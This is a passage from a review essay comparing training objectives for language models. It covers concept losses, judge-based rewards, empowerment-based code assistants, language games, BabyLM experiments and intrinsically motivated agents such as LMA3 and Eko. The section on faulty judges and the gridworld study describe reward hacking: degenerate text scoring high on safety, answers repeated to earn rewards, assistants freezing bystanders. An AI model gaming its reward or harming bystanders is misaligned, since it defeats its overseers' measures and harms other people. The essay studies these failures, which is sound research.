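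These goals are plans for a text, copied from the training text itself. A fraudster's letter would supply the goal "Please reply with your password" in the same way that the customer's letter supplies the refund. Developers decide what to copy and where to put it, but they need not approve of the goal. A human purpose enters later, when a user writes a goal between the markers. This resembles stating a purpose in the prompt, as Hubinger and colleagues proposed, except that here the model has been trained to work towards a stated ending. All of these experiments fine-tuned models that others had pretrained, and Thankaraj and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

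### Predicting a meaning instead of a word

Another group of methods changes what the model predicts without giving it anything to aim for. Under the next-token loss, a model that expects "put" when the text says "placed" has made a mistake, even if both words would do. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, would count either as correct. They find words that could replace the original in its context, then use the loss

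L = −log₂ (sum of the probabilities of all the words in the set)

Suppose the text is "This sticker can be placed here", and the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2 and "positioned", "attached" and "put" 0.1 each. The next-token loss is −log₂ 0.2 ≈ 2.3 bits. The concept loss uses the sum of the four probabilities, so it is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. It would fall to zero if they added up to 1, however the model divided that total among the four words.

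Zhang and colleagues apply this to single-token nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up about a quarter of the text, and keep the ordinary loss for everything else. They can also mix the two losses on the selected words. To choose the synonyms, they take the model's 100 most likely next tokens and either measure how similar each token's internal representation is to the original word's, or prompt a post-trained version of the model to pick the ones that preserve the meaning.

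Nine models with between 1 and 8 billion weights were post-trained on about 2 million tokens of text. Their judgements of how similar two sentences are became closer to people's, and their scores improved on science and factual questions but not on tests of common sense. Sets of random words did not produce the same benefit, so it seems to come from the words' meanings and not just from having several acceptable answers.

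*Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version that averages the logarithms of the words' probabilities instead of adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm. That loss is lowest when every word in the set is equally likely, so it pushes the model to give a rare synonym the same probability as a common one. The sets can also be loose, listing "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake". Iyer and colleagues report better results than ordinary training on seven tests, but some of the margins are small. On detecting fake news, the best concept-trained model scored 0.718 and the best ordinary one 0.713, and these were chosen from 32 concept-trained models and 8 ordinary ones.

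The method relies on a person or machine to judge which words mean the same thing, but that judgement gives the model no reason to prefer an honest letter to a fraudulent one. A model predicting the fraudster's next word would get credit for "passcode" as well as "password".

### When the judge is wrong

The main objection to putting preferences into pretraining is that training improves a score that is only a proxy for what people want. How much damage a scoring error does depends on how training uses the score. In the conditional-training example, the scorer missed one fraudulent letter in ten, and the model learned to write a fraudulent letter about 1% of the time. The model imitates whatever the scorer passed, in proportion to how often it appeared in the text.

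A model that writes its own candidates can do much worse, because training makes the candidates the judge ranks first more likely, even if similar text was rare in the original data. If the judge always mistakenly ranked one kind of fraudulent letter first, the model could end up writing it nearly every time.

In one comparison, Tan and colleagues trained a model on its own continuations, one at a time, with no judge. It collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols, yet its safety score was 99.5, the highest in the table. The model wasn't trained to raise that score, but training that rewarded only safety would not have discouraged this outcome. Tan and colleagues therefore reward quality as well as safety. This discourages gibberish, but not a well-written letter that deceives the judge.

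Their results should be read with some care because GPT-OSS-120B both supplied the rewards and graded the final tests in the main quality and factuality runs, so some of the improvement may come from learning that model's preferences. In a separate comparison, they trained with a smaller judge and kept GPT-OSS-120B for grading. The trained model's writing then beat the original model's in 72.1% of comparisons, against 84.3% when GPT-OSS-120B did both. The win rate may be lower only because the smaller judge is less accurate. Even so, 72.1% is well above half, so learning GPT-OSS-120B's preferences can't explain the whole gain. On standard tests with fixed answers, which need no judge, the model trained for quality improved more modestly, from 47.6 to 50.8.

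The smaller judge was itself trained using other models. For quality, a larger model deliberately spoiled passages of human text, and the judge was trained to tell the original from the spoiled version. For safety, the larger model labelled each passage eight times, and the researchers kept only the passages on which all eight labels agreed. This removes doubtful cases but not errors the larger model makes consistently. Before this training, the judge tended to rate passages that seemed complete above those that fitted the preceding text. The researchers noticed this bias by reading its judgements and say the training helped to correct it. Because the method uses one generation of models to train the next, it could also pass on biases that nobody noticed.

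Dong and colleagues check the guess against the text instead of using a judge. They say that in an earlier method, which rewarded helpful reasoning, a model could earn the reward by repeating the answer in its reasoning. Requiring an exact match makes cheating harder. Hatamizadeh and colleagues keep the comparison copy of their model slightly out of date for a similar reason. If the copy kept up with the model perfectly, the difference between their predictions would shrink towards zero, and the model might learn some degenerate way to increase it. They still update the copy, because otherwise it would soon be too different from the model to show whether a thought had helped.

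These safeguards work because the text supplies the right answer, but for the same reason the rewards can't favour an honest letter over a fraudulent one. Preferring honesty requires a judgement that the text doesn't contain, and somebody has to make sure that judgement is right. Tan and colleagues' factuality judge is a compromise, because it checks the model's writing against both a human original and its own knowledge. But it is instructed to assume that the original is accurate, so if the original is a fraudster's letter, the judge counts his claim that the account is frozen as true.

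Even an accurate judge of this kind has only the text as input. It can rate whether a reply about a doubled bill is coherent, safe and factual, but not whether the reply left the customer better able to sort out the bill. Proposals based on empowerment are meant to measure something closer to that.

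## Proposals that judge text by what it does for a person

An assistant can give a customer a clear, accurate answer about her doubled bill and still leave her unable to get the bill corrected. To tell whether the answer helped, someone has to look at what she can do after reading it. Some researchers therefore want to train assistants to increase people's influence over what happens next. Others want models to learn language by getting a listener to understand something, as children do.

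### Measuring a person's influence

Empowerment measures how much someone's actions can affect what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose her actions.

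Suppose the customer rings the energy company and hears a menu with four buttons. If each button connects her to a different department, her choice determines which of four things happens. Her choice carries the most information about the outcome when she presses the buttons equally often, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four buttons play the same recording, it is 0. If three play the recording and one reaches a clerk, her empowerment is 1 bit, which she gets by pressing the clerk's button half the time.

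Many researchers use a simpler quantity, effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures the influence of the person's actions as she actually chooses them. If the customer always presses 1, her effective empowerment is 0 even when all four buttons work, because the outcome is predictable.

Maximising a user's empowerment is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know what she wants. Suppose an assistant decides that the customer with the broken kettle wants a new one, and orders it. If she wanted her money back, she now has to undo the order. Finding her receipt and the shop's returns form would have helped her either way. Earlier work mostly tested this idea in gridworlds, which are simple games played on a grid, or trained an agent to increase its own empowerment.

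### Finishing the predictable part

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. They started from the familiar complaint that a programmer accepts a large block of suggested code, then spends her time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. They wanted the assistant to write the routine code and stop when it reaches a decision.

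Their method, Empower, works on programs that somebody has already written. The training program picks a random point in one of them and treats everything before that point as the code so far. A language model then gives a probability to each token that follows. It sees only the code, and not the problem that the code is meant to solve. The method selects the longest stretch for which

−log₂ p(stretch | code so far) < η

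where η is a threshold that the researchers choose. This is the same as requiring the whole stretch to have a probability above 2^(−η).

Suppose a programmer at the energy company has typed "for reading in", and the program continues with "readings", a colon, a new line and "if". The model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The first two together have a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, the first three 0.684, and all four 0.205. With η = 1, the cut-off is 0.5, so the method selects the first three tokens. The researchers then train the assistant to produce those three tokens after "for reading in". The programmer can then begin the new line with "if" to skip the estimated readings, or do something else with them.

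Empower uses its purpose to decide where each example ends. The assistant then learns to imitate the selected stretches with the usual next-token loss. It never gets a reward for what a programmer goes on to achieve. Empower is therefore closer to the Olmo developers' choice of which pages to repeat than to training with a judge.

In the experiments, a language model wrote the training text, although the paper describes it as human-written. Ellis and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, attempt 4,138 questions from a programming competition site, and they kept the attempts whether or not they worked. For a second set of experiments, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the programs instead.

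### Results with simulated and real programmers

In the simulations, one of those two larger models played the programmer and a smaller model played the assistant. In each round, the assistant suggested some code, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to ten tokens. They had up to 50 rounds for each of 554 problems, and a program counted as a success only if it passed every test.

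According to the paper's abstract, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. The tables show gains of about that size only when Llama-3.1-8B was the assistant. The largest gain came with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, where the success rate was 28.2% with Empower and 9.7% with an assistant trained to produce the next 20 tokens. Across all six pairs of models, the gain over that baseline ranges from 31% to 191% and averages about 107%.

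Part of the gain comes from a weak baseline. In the pair with the largest gain, the same assistant with no extra training reached 17.0%, so fine-tuning on 20-token stretches had made it worse. Empower's gain over that assistant is 66%. In another pair, Empower reached 21.8% and an assistant with no extra training, limited to ten tokens, reached 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Empower came first in all six pairs, but the tables have no row for the simulated programmer working alone, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from helping the programmer and how much from hindering it less.

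Ellis and colleagues also counted the programmer's effort. They multiplied each success by

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

so that a correct program scores about 0.87 if the programmer had to read 400 suggested tokens and write 200 of her own. Empower came first on this measure too. An assistant can score badly on it despite having many suggestions accepted. In the pair with the largest gain, the programmer accepted 54% of the suggestions from the untrained assistant with the ten-token limit and only 32% of Empower's, but finished far more working programs with Empower.

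Eighteen people then tried two assistants based on Llama-3.1-8B. One had been trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, with a limit of 20 tokens. Each person worked on one of two small Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant. If people had no preference, a result at least that strong would occur about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

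The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, 38% fewer than the other assistant's 333, and they were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of them, a 31% higher rate than the other assistant's 6.2%, and deleted about a quarter fewer characters from each accepted suggestion. On these figures, a typical participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so the assistant people preferred wrote less for them.

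This is reasonable evidence that programmers dislike being interrupted with long guesses. It is weaker evidence for empowerment, because the other assistant had no training and nobody tried a version simply limited to shorter suggestions. Ellis and colleagues also don't report whether people finished more working programs with Empower, which would be a more direct measure of what people could do.

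### From predictable text to influence

Ellis and colleagues connect their rule to effective empowerment in a few steps. They treat the programmer's next token as her action and the later text as the state it influences. Given the code so far, her influence is

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. If her next token is easy to predict, H is small, so her influence in writing it must be small too. The assistant may as well write it for her.

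The inequality does not guarantee that a high-entropy choice gives her much influence. Suppose she is about to write a comment and is equally likely to begin it with "check" or "test". The choice carries 1 bit of entropy, but the later code will be the same either way, so the choice gives her almost no influence. The rule would still stop and leave the comment to her, but this mistake only means she has to type a little more.

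Ellis and colleagues can't compute the entropy itself, because they don't know how likely programmers are to write each token. They estimate it from the probability that a language model gives to the token that appears in the program. They call this a rough approximation, but the error can be more serious than that suggests. Suppose the company gives a discount to customers who use 100 units or more, and programmers in this position write ">" nine times in ten and ">=" otherwise. The entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits for a program that contains ">" and 3.3 bits for one that contains ">=". With η = 1, the assistant would learn from nine programs in ten to fill in ">", and from the tenth to stop. If it fills in ">" here and the programmer doesn't notice, customers who use exactly 100 units lose their discount. Entropy doesn't reflect this loss, because it depends only on how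 likely each choice is.

The threshold also matters. In the simulated tests, η was 0.32, so by the paper's formula the assistant suggested a stretch of text only if its probability was at least 0.8. In the study with people, η was 4, which lowered the cut-off to 1/16, or about 0.06. At that setting, the suggestion would have included the "if" in the billing program. Ellis and colleagues say people preferred the assistant because it continues only while it is confident of what they will type, but 1/16 is a low probability to call confident. They chose this setting because participants in a pilot study tended to like it, so human preferences did enter the method, through η.

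The method never measures anyone's influence with and without the assistant. It assumes that a person who reaches a decision sooner has gained influence, which is plausible for routine code. Ellis and colleagues expect this to hold for other kinds of writing too. With the 0.8 cut-off, an assistant for letters would stop after "I would therefore like a" if the model gave "refund" a probability of 0.6. If the customer had already written that she had bought another kettle, and this raised the probability to 0.96, the assistant would write "refund" for her. It would also complete a fraudster's stock phrases.

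### Learning a language by being understood

Empower starts with a model that can already write. Other researchers think training should have a purpose from the start, because people learn language to get things done. An early proposal, *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning* (2016), equated understanding a language with being able to cooperate with people who use it.

Beuls and Van Eecke (2024) make the fullest recent case for this approach in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* They describe a child who hears "bear gone" as her toy bear disappears, and guesses that the words refer to what she has just seen. When she later hears "ball gone" as a ball disappears, she can work out what "bear", "ball" and "gone" each contribute. Her guesses are often wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke mention a Flemish toddler who heard adults say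 "goed weekend" when leaving his nursery, and began to say it at home whenever he left the room for a few minutes. A child corrects such mistakes by using the words and finding out whether they work.

Beuls and Van Eecke argue that a language model, which gets only the words, can learn from their frequencies which ones have similar meanings, but not why anyone said them. They blame this for several weaknesses of language models, including invented facts, poor logical reasoning and the need for enormous amounts of text. Their point about reasoning is now less convincing for models that have also been through reinforcement learning, such as those that won Olympiad gold. Their point about quantity still holds. They estimate that a person has been exposed to around 200 million words by the age of 20, while the Olmo models trained on trillions of tokens.

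Their alternative is a language game, which they illustrate with ten simulated agents that start with no words. In each round, two of the agents, a speaker and a listener, see a scene of three to ten geometrical objects. They perceive each object as 20 numbers, such as its area, its colour values and its position. The program picks one object as the topic and reveals it only to the speaker. The speaker says a word, the listener points to an object, and the speaker then shows whether that was the right one.

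For an agent, a word's meaning consists of a typical value, a spread and a weight for each of the 20 numbers. A number exactly at the typical value counts as a similarity of 1, and one that differs from it by the spread counts as e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. The weighted average gives the similarity between the word and the object. Each word also has a score between 0 and 1 for how well established it is. To choose a word, the speaker calculates

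score × (similarity to the topic − similarity to the closest other object)

Suppose "walibu" has a score of 0.6 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, while "demoxu" has a score of 0.9 and similarities of 0.7 and 0.6. "Walibu" gets 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.18 and "demoxu" gets 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.09, so the speaker says "walibu". If the listener points to the right object, both agents raise their score for "walibu" by 0.1, shift its meaning towards that object, and slightly lower the scores of competing words such as "demoxu". If the listener points to the wrong object, both agents lower their score for "walibu" by 0.1. A speaker with no suitable word makes one up, and a listener who has never heard the word learns it from the speaker's pointing.

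The agents understood each other about 90% of the time after 50,000 rounds (about 10,000 per agent, with two agents in each round) and 99.5% of the time after a million (about 200,000 per agent). The method also works on chemical measurements of wine and records of card payments, since it requires only a list of numbers for each item.

Unlike next-token pretraining, this game gives the speaker a goal and a way to check whether it has achieved it. The agents acquire labels that no human would understand, and the game has no grammar. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a second experiment in which a learner picks up English questions from a tutor, but they say they aren't offering a replacement for language models.

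### Small language models that learn by talking

Other researchers have tried to add communicative success to the training of ordinary but very small language models. Much of this work belongs to BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child hears. In *BabyLM Turns 3*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) announced a new track for models that learn by interacting with a teacher.

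Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, replaced pointing with questions. A speaker model reads a passage and summarises it. A listener model, whose weights stay fixed, sees only the summary and has to answer a question about the passage. The reward is the overlap between its answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. A speaker could earn a high reward by copying out the whole passage, so the researchers subtract a penalty for length:

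score = (1 − λ) × overlap − λ × (length of summary / length of passage)

Suppose the passage is a 100-token letter about a bill, and a 40-token summary is enough for the listener to answer correctly. With λ = 0.1, the summary scores 0.9 − 0.04 = 0.86, while a full copy scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With λ = 0, both score 1.

Stöpler and colleagues first checked whether the listener would give worse answers if the text was scrambled or incomplete, since otherwise the reward could not teach grammar. The answers did get worse, but removing common words such as "the" and "of" made little difference.

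They then tried to train a speaker almost from scratch, alternating the game with next-token prediction. In four runs the reward never rose, and the model soon produced nonsense. Starting from a pretrained model with 60 million weights worked better. With no penalty for length, the reward went up, but the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%. With a heavy penalty, the speaker began to drop the small words that the listener could do without. None of the models got better at grammar, though the training lasted only 240 steps, which may have been too short to show an effect.

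In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 135 million parameters on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. They tested whether it gave a higher probability to a child's real reply than to a random one of the same length. It did so 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a standard BabyLM model. They then tried reinforcement learning with four different rewards, all of which lowered its accuracy, to between 60.6% and 63.7%. Preference tuning on pairs of real and random replies raised it to 68.4%. Neither method improved the model's grammar.

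These results are weaker evidence of communicative success than the paper's title suggests. Two of the four rewards measured how closely the model's reply resembled one written by a larger model, and the other two were a larger model's ratings of the reply. The model could receive all four without anyone understanding what it wrote. The preference tuning also used the same kind of pairs as the test, so an improvement on that test was to be expected.

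Padovani and colleagues describe two other attempts from 2025. Nikolaus and Fourtassi rewarded a model for saying things that a parent would be unlikely to query. It produced fewer ungrammatical sentences but did little or no better on grammar tests. Ma and colleagues used a more advanced model as a teacher and found that the student model learned words better than one trained on prediction alone. So far, interaction has helped with vocabulary in one study, and in the others models have mainly improved at whatever the reward measured.

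### More options, and for whom

A person doesn't always want more influence. A customer who wants her bill corrected may not want to choose between eight ways of disputing it. Eight options that all work give her log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while an assistant that corrects the bill without offering a choice gives her 0. The definition also counts all outcomes equally, so the option of having her electricity cut off adds as much empowerment as the option of a refund. People also sometimes give up options deliberately, such as by putting savings in an account they can't touch for a year.

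An assistant could also raise a person's effective empowerment by making her less sure what she wants. Suppose the customer with the kettle is 96% likely to ask for a refund and 4% likely to ask for a replacement, and the shop will do whichever she asks. Her effective empowerment is then 0.24 bits. If an assistant made her equally likely to ask for either, it would rise to 1 bit, although she would have no more power over the shop than before. Empower cannot learn to do this, because its training text is fixed and the assistant's suggestions cannot change what the programmer wrote next. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment in live conversations might learn it.

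Increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that her colleagues can no longer arrange their own work. They tested this on five-by-five boards where a user and a bystander each try to reach a square, and an assistant moves boxes that may block their way. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

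| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so these figures don't show how much the bystanders lost. In one case, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target square, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the square for the rest of the game. In another, an assistant left a bystander shut in a corner because letting it out wouldn't have helped the user.

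The objection applies more strongly to the usual alternative, inferring the user's goal and pursuing it. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring assistant did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already treated the bystander's movements as random. If they are right, its better result comes from that assumption rather than from any concern for the bystander.

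They also tried maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the bystander had been losing influence, this increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her own squares less often. Someone has to decide how much weight each person gets, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do. When Ellis and colleagues apply empowerment to text, they consider only the writer and leave out everyone else, including the people who will read or depend on what she writes.

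Communicative success has a similar gap. In the language game, the speaker and the listener both want the listener to find the right object, so a success for one is a success for the other. But a fraudster also communicates successfully when his reader understands his letter and sends her password. Beuls and Van Eecke raise a related worry about rewards in general. The number of times a shop's door opens is a good sign of how busy the shop is, until the manager pays the staff to increase it and they open and close the door themselves. Beuls and Van Eecke doubt that anyone can find a measure of human communication that can't be cheated this way, and having real people judge every attempt would take far too long.

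It is also unclear whether these methods work outside small settings. Ellis and colleagues tested only competition-style problems, and they acknowledge that everyday code may need a better estimate of what a programmer will write. Yang and colleagues looked three moves ahead on a board of 25 squares. For the customer with the doubled bill, the state that matters may be whether the charge is gone a month later, which depends on clerks, meter readings and her own persistence. Mutual information is hard to estimate over such a long span, and Empower avoids the problem by looking only at the text. In the language games, a random draw decides what the speaker must talk about, so the agents learn to convey a message without choosing it.

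## Proposals for systems that set their own goals

Some researchers want systems that set their own goals, unlike the designers of the language games. They look to curiosity and play for ways to build such systems.

### The case for motivation from within

Lieberman (2020) argues in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems* that machine learning relies too much on goals that come from outside the system. In reinforcement learning, for example, only the reward motivates the system. He thinks this is why such systems can't explain themselves even when they work well, since they can't express an explanation in terms of their own goals or their users'. He says human organisations that rely only on incentives similarly become rigid or dictatorial, while those that engage people's own motivation lose some efficiency but can be more inventive.

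Lieberman would prefer a system with internal goals that, when given a task, works out whether and how the task fits them. For example, a clerk who enjoys puzzles might look into a doubled bill to find out what happened, while a clerk paid for each complaint she closes might just close it. He calls such a system "self-supervised", though the term usually refers to learning to predict held-back data.

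His point about explanations is much less convincing now, because today's assistants readily explain an answer in terms of what the user wants, even though developers trained them with the kind of reward he criticises. Those explanations may not describe what happened inside the model.

The review *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) adds arguments from engineering and animal behavior. An engineer who builds a dishwashing robot has to decide how much weight to give speed, breakages, noise and energy use, and those weights may be wrong once the robot moves to a student canteen with no delicate glassware. Animals seem more flexible. Rats will explore a maze even when they could stay in a cage with free food, and monkeys give up some of their reward for information that brings them no reward.

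An animal may walk to a well because it is thirsty, and thirst may serve some further goal, but the explanations have to stop somewhere. In the review, they stop at a single permanent objective, such as exploring, and thirst is a temporary means of keeping the animal able to explore. Most theories of behaviour instead treat curiosity as a means of finding more food later. The rats' behaviour in the maze fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

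### Curiosity as a formula

Researchers disagree about what makes a reward intrinsic. The 2026 review counts a reward as intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own habits of action. A reward for doing something unusual is intrinsic by this definition because it shrinks as the action becomes a habit, whereas sugar is an extrinsic reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, describe a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards.

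One common drive is information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty:

information gain = H(belief before) − H(belief after)

Here H is entropy, in bits. Suppose a billing agent thinks the March reading is equally likely to be estimated or real, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Checking the meter record would settle the question, gaining 1 bit. The customer's memory is right three times in four, so asking her would leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty, gaining only 0.19 bits. An agent with this drive would check the record first.

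Information gain differs from surprise. An agent rewarded whenever its predictions fail can end up watching a television that shows random static, because it never learns to predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent that seeks information should stop watching once it has worked out that the static is random. The review still lists the noisy TV as a trap for such agents, but only if they don't know the picture is random and keep looking for something to learn.

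Exact information gain is usually too hard to calculate. In a talk that Hadi reports in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, Keller, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described a substitute that takes less computation. Developers train several models of the world and reward the agent for going where the models' predictions differ. If three models put the probability of an event at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is 0.06. With random static, the models all learn to predict the same average, so the variance falls to zero.

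Learning progress rewards improvement instead:

progress = earlier error − present error

Suppose an agent has a familiar ball, a new toy and a television, and its reward is the drop in its prediction error. The error stays at 0.1 for the ball and at 1 for the television, but falls from 0.9 to 0.6 for the toy. The agent earns 0.3 from the toy and nothing from the others, so it plays with the toy until its predictions stop improving. An agent with several goals can track its success rate on each one in the same way, and practise those where the rate is changing.

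In active inference, agents choose the action with the lowest expected free energy, which combines curiosity with preferences:

G = expected value of −log₂ p(outcome) − expected information gain

The probability p here expresses how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, as when a body "predicts" a temperature of 37°C. Suppose a mouse in a warm nest gives warmth a preference of 0.9 and cold 0.1. If it stays, it will certainly be warm and learn nothing, so G = −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15. Nearby is a burrow that is either always warm or always cold, with equal chances. Going in would teach the mouse which, a gain of 1 bit, so

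G = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 3.32 − 1 ≈ 0.74

The mouse stays in its nest. If its preferences were weaker, at 0.6 for warmth and 0.4 for cold, staying would have a G of 0.74 and exploring a G of 0.03, so it would explore.

Without the information term, the mouse would have no reason to leave. Critics call this the dark-room problem, since an agent that seeks only the sensations it prefers could shut itself in a dark room with food and water. The information term gives the agent a reason to go out, but only while there is something left to learn and its preferences aren't too strong. Of these drives, only expected free energy lets a designer build in a human purpose, for example by making a correct bill the preferred outcome.

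The review favours another drive, the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for keeping open the widest variety of future actions and situations. When all paths are equally likely, their variety is the logarithm of their number, so an agent with four possible actions an hour, each leading somewhere different, has 4¹⁰ paths over ten hours, or 20 bits of variety. Empowerment, applied to the agent's own actions, is a related drive that counts only the variety the agent controls.

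A sensible reward formula can still produce strange behaviour. Keller showed that a simulated swimmer, rewarded for prediction errors, stayed in one place twitching its joints and never went near a ball it could have played with. He also compared simulated fish under several drives with young zebrafish held still in front of a moving picture. When swimming no longer moves the picture, a real fish tries for a while, gives up, and later tries again. Hadi reports that simulated fish with the standard drives, including model disagreement and learning progress, settled into a single behaviour, such as swimming at full power throughout. Only Keller's drive reproduced the switching between trying and giving up. Under this drive, the simulated fish first learns how water normally behaves, then is rewarded for changes in how far its new surroundings depart from that. This is one behaviour in one animal,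 but it suggests that curiosity may need some prior expectations about the world.

### Goals in words

Curiosity can guide an agent's exploration without giving it a particular goal. Autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") generate their own goals, choose among them and practise achieving them. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) excludes agents that only follow instructions from this category, because someone else sets their goals. It also notes that researchers have generally modelled autotelic agents as learning alone, without the social learning that people rely on.

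In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues argue that agents that set their own goals in isolation would not learn goals that people care about. People learn the piano or finish college partly because others value these things, and they pass on their goals largely through language. The researchers' system, LMA3, therefore uses ChatGPT as a crude stand-in for human culture.

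The agent works in a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It makes 25 moves per attempt, choosing each time from about 30 to 50 possible actions, and the kitchen always starts in the same state. After each attempt, ChatGPT reads the record and lists up to ten things the agent achieved and the step at which it achieved each. In response to a separate prompt, ChatGPT judges whether the agent did achieve them. The agent then stores the shortest sequence of moves it has found for each goal.

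After 4,000 attempts, ChatGPT also proposes harder goals, such as serving a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair, and breaks each one into two to four steps that the agent has already mastered. The agent runs the stored sequences one after another, sometimes cutting the last one short, then tries random actions, favouring those it has rarely used.

The researchers wrote a list of 69 goals, such as slicing the yellow potato, and did not show it to the agent. At the end, they searched the agent's stored sequences with a hand-written checker and found ones that achieved 98% of the goals. The agent had therefore done nearly everything on the list at some point, though it had not always recorded what it did under the right description. An agent trained on the list from the start reached 100%.

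LMA3 also produced about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 attempts. Some were rather abstract, such as "waste food" or tidying the kitchen by putting the knife away. Others probably described the same thing in different words, as "grab" and "pick up" do. Most of the variety came from describing what had already happened. Adding the step that proposes new goals increased the variety only slightly, and nearly all the proposals were recipes. Replacing eleven plain examples in the prompt with more imaginative ones had a larger and more lasting effect, so the researchers' taste influenced what the agent practised.

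ChatGPT also made mistakes as a judge. When people checked 100 attempts, they found that it had passed 9% of the failures and failed 9% of the successes. Because the agent keeps only the shortest sequence for each goal, a shorter sequence that ChatGPT passed by mistake could replace one that worked.

These results show that a language model can supply goals that people recognise. Every agent in the comparison had either ChatGPT or the hand-written list, so the comparison doesn't show that an isolated agent would fail to find these goals. Many of the 69 goals are also simple combinations of an action and an object, which an agent exploring at random might well achieve.

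### Agents with no assigned task

LMA3 has a separate component for proposing goals. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instead prompted one small language model, Qwen3-4B, both to propose its own tasks and to carry them out. They instructed it to be curious, let it list, read and write files, and gave it a memory file that persisted between runs.

Nachkov and colleagues report observations rather than scores. Left to itself, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for square numbers. These exercises are common in the text such models learn from, so the agent's choices may largely reflect how often they appear there. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a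 task and set itself the same task again. It could find the program that ran it and answer questions about that program, but it did not seem to recognise the program as its own.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is this machine playing?* whether a more capable model would find things to do without an instruction to generate tasks. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, a simulated body on an island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, called Eko, received the positions of objects as text and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Each session began with the word "Begin", and software prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. The island and the conversation reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. Thirteen copies ran separately for 30 hours each.

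The agents soon began doing different things. Eight climbed the tallest peak, while one spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Others tried bowling or used the ring as a basketball hoop. One agent started juggling without being asked and reported catching and rethrowing two blocks for 50 cycles. It then noticed that this had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw needs to go up and come down, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

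Cloos and colleagues describe the behaviour as play because the agents invented rules, returned to activities in new forms, pretended that objects were something else, and easily changed or dropped their own goals. They leave open whether the agents enjoyed it. A Claude model identified and scored the episodes of play, so the scores may favour behaviour typical of Claude models. Agents based on Opus 4.7 had total scores about five times as high as those based on Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model.

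The researchers then gave these agents an hour each on four assigned goals and compared them with 13 newcomers. One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the tallest peak, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

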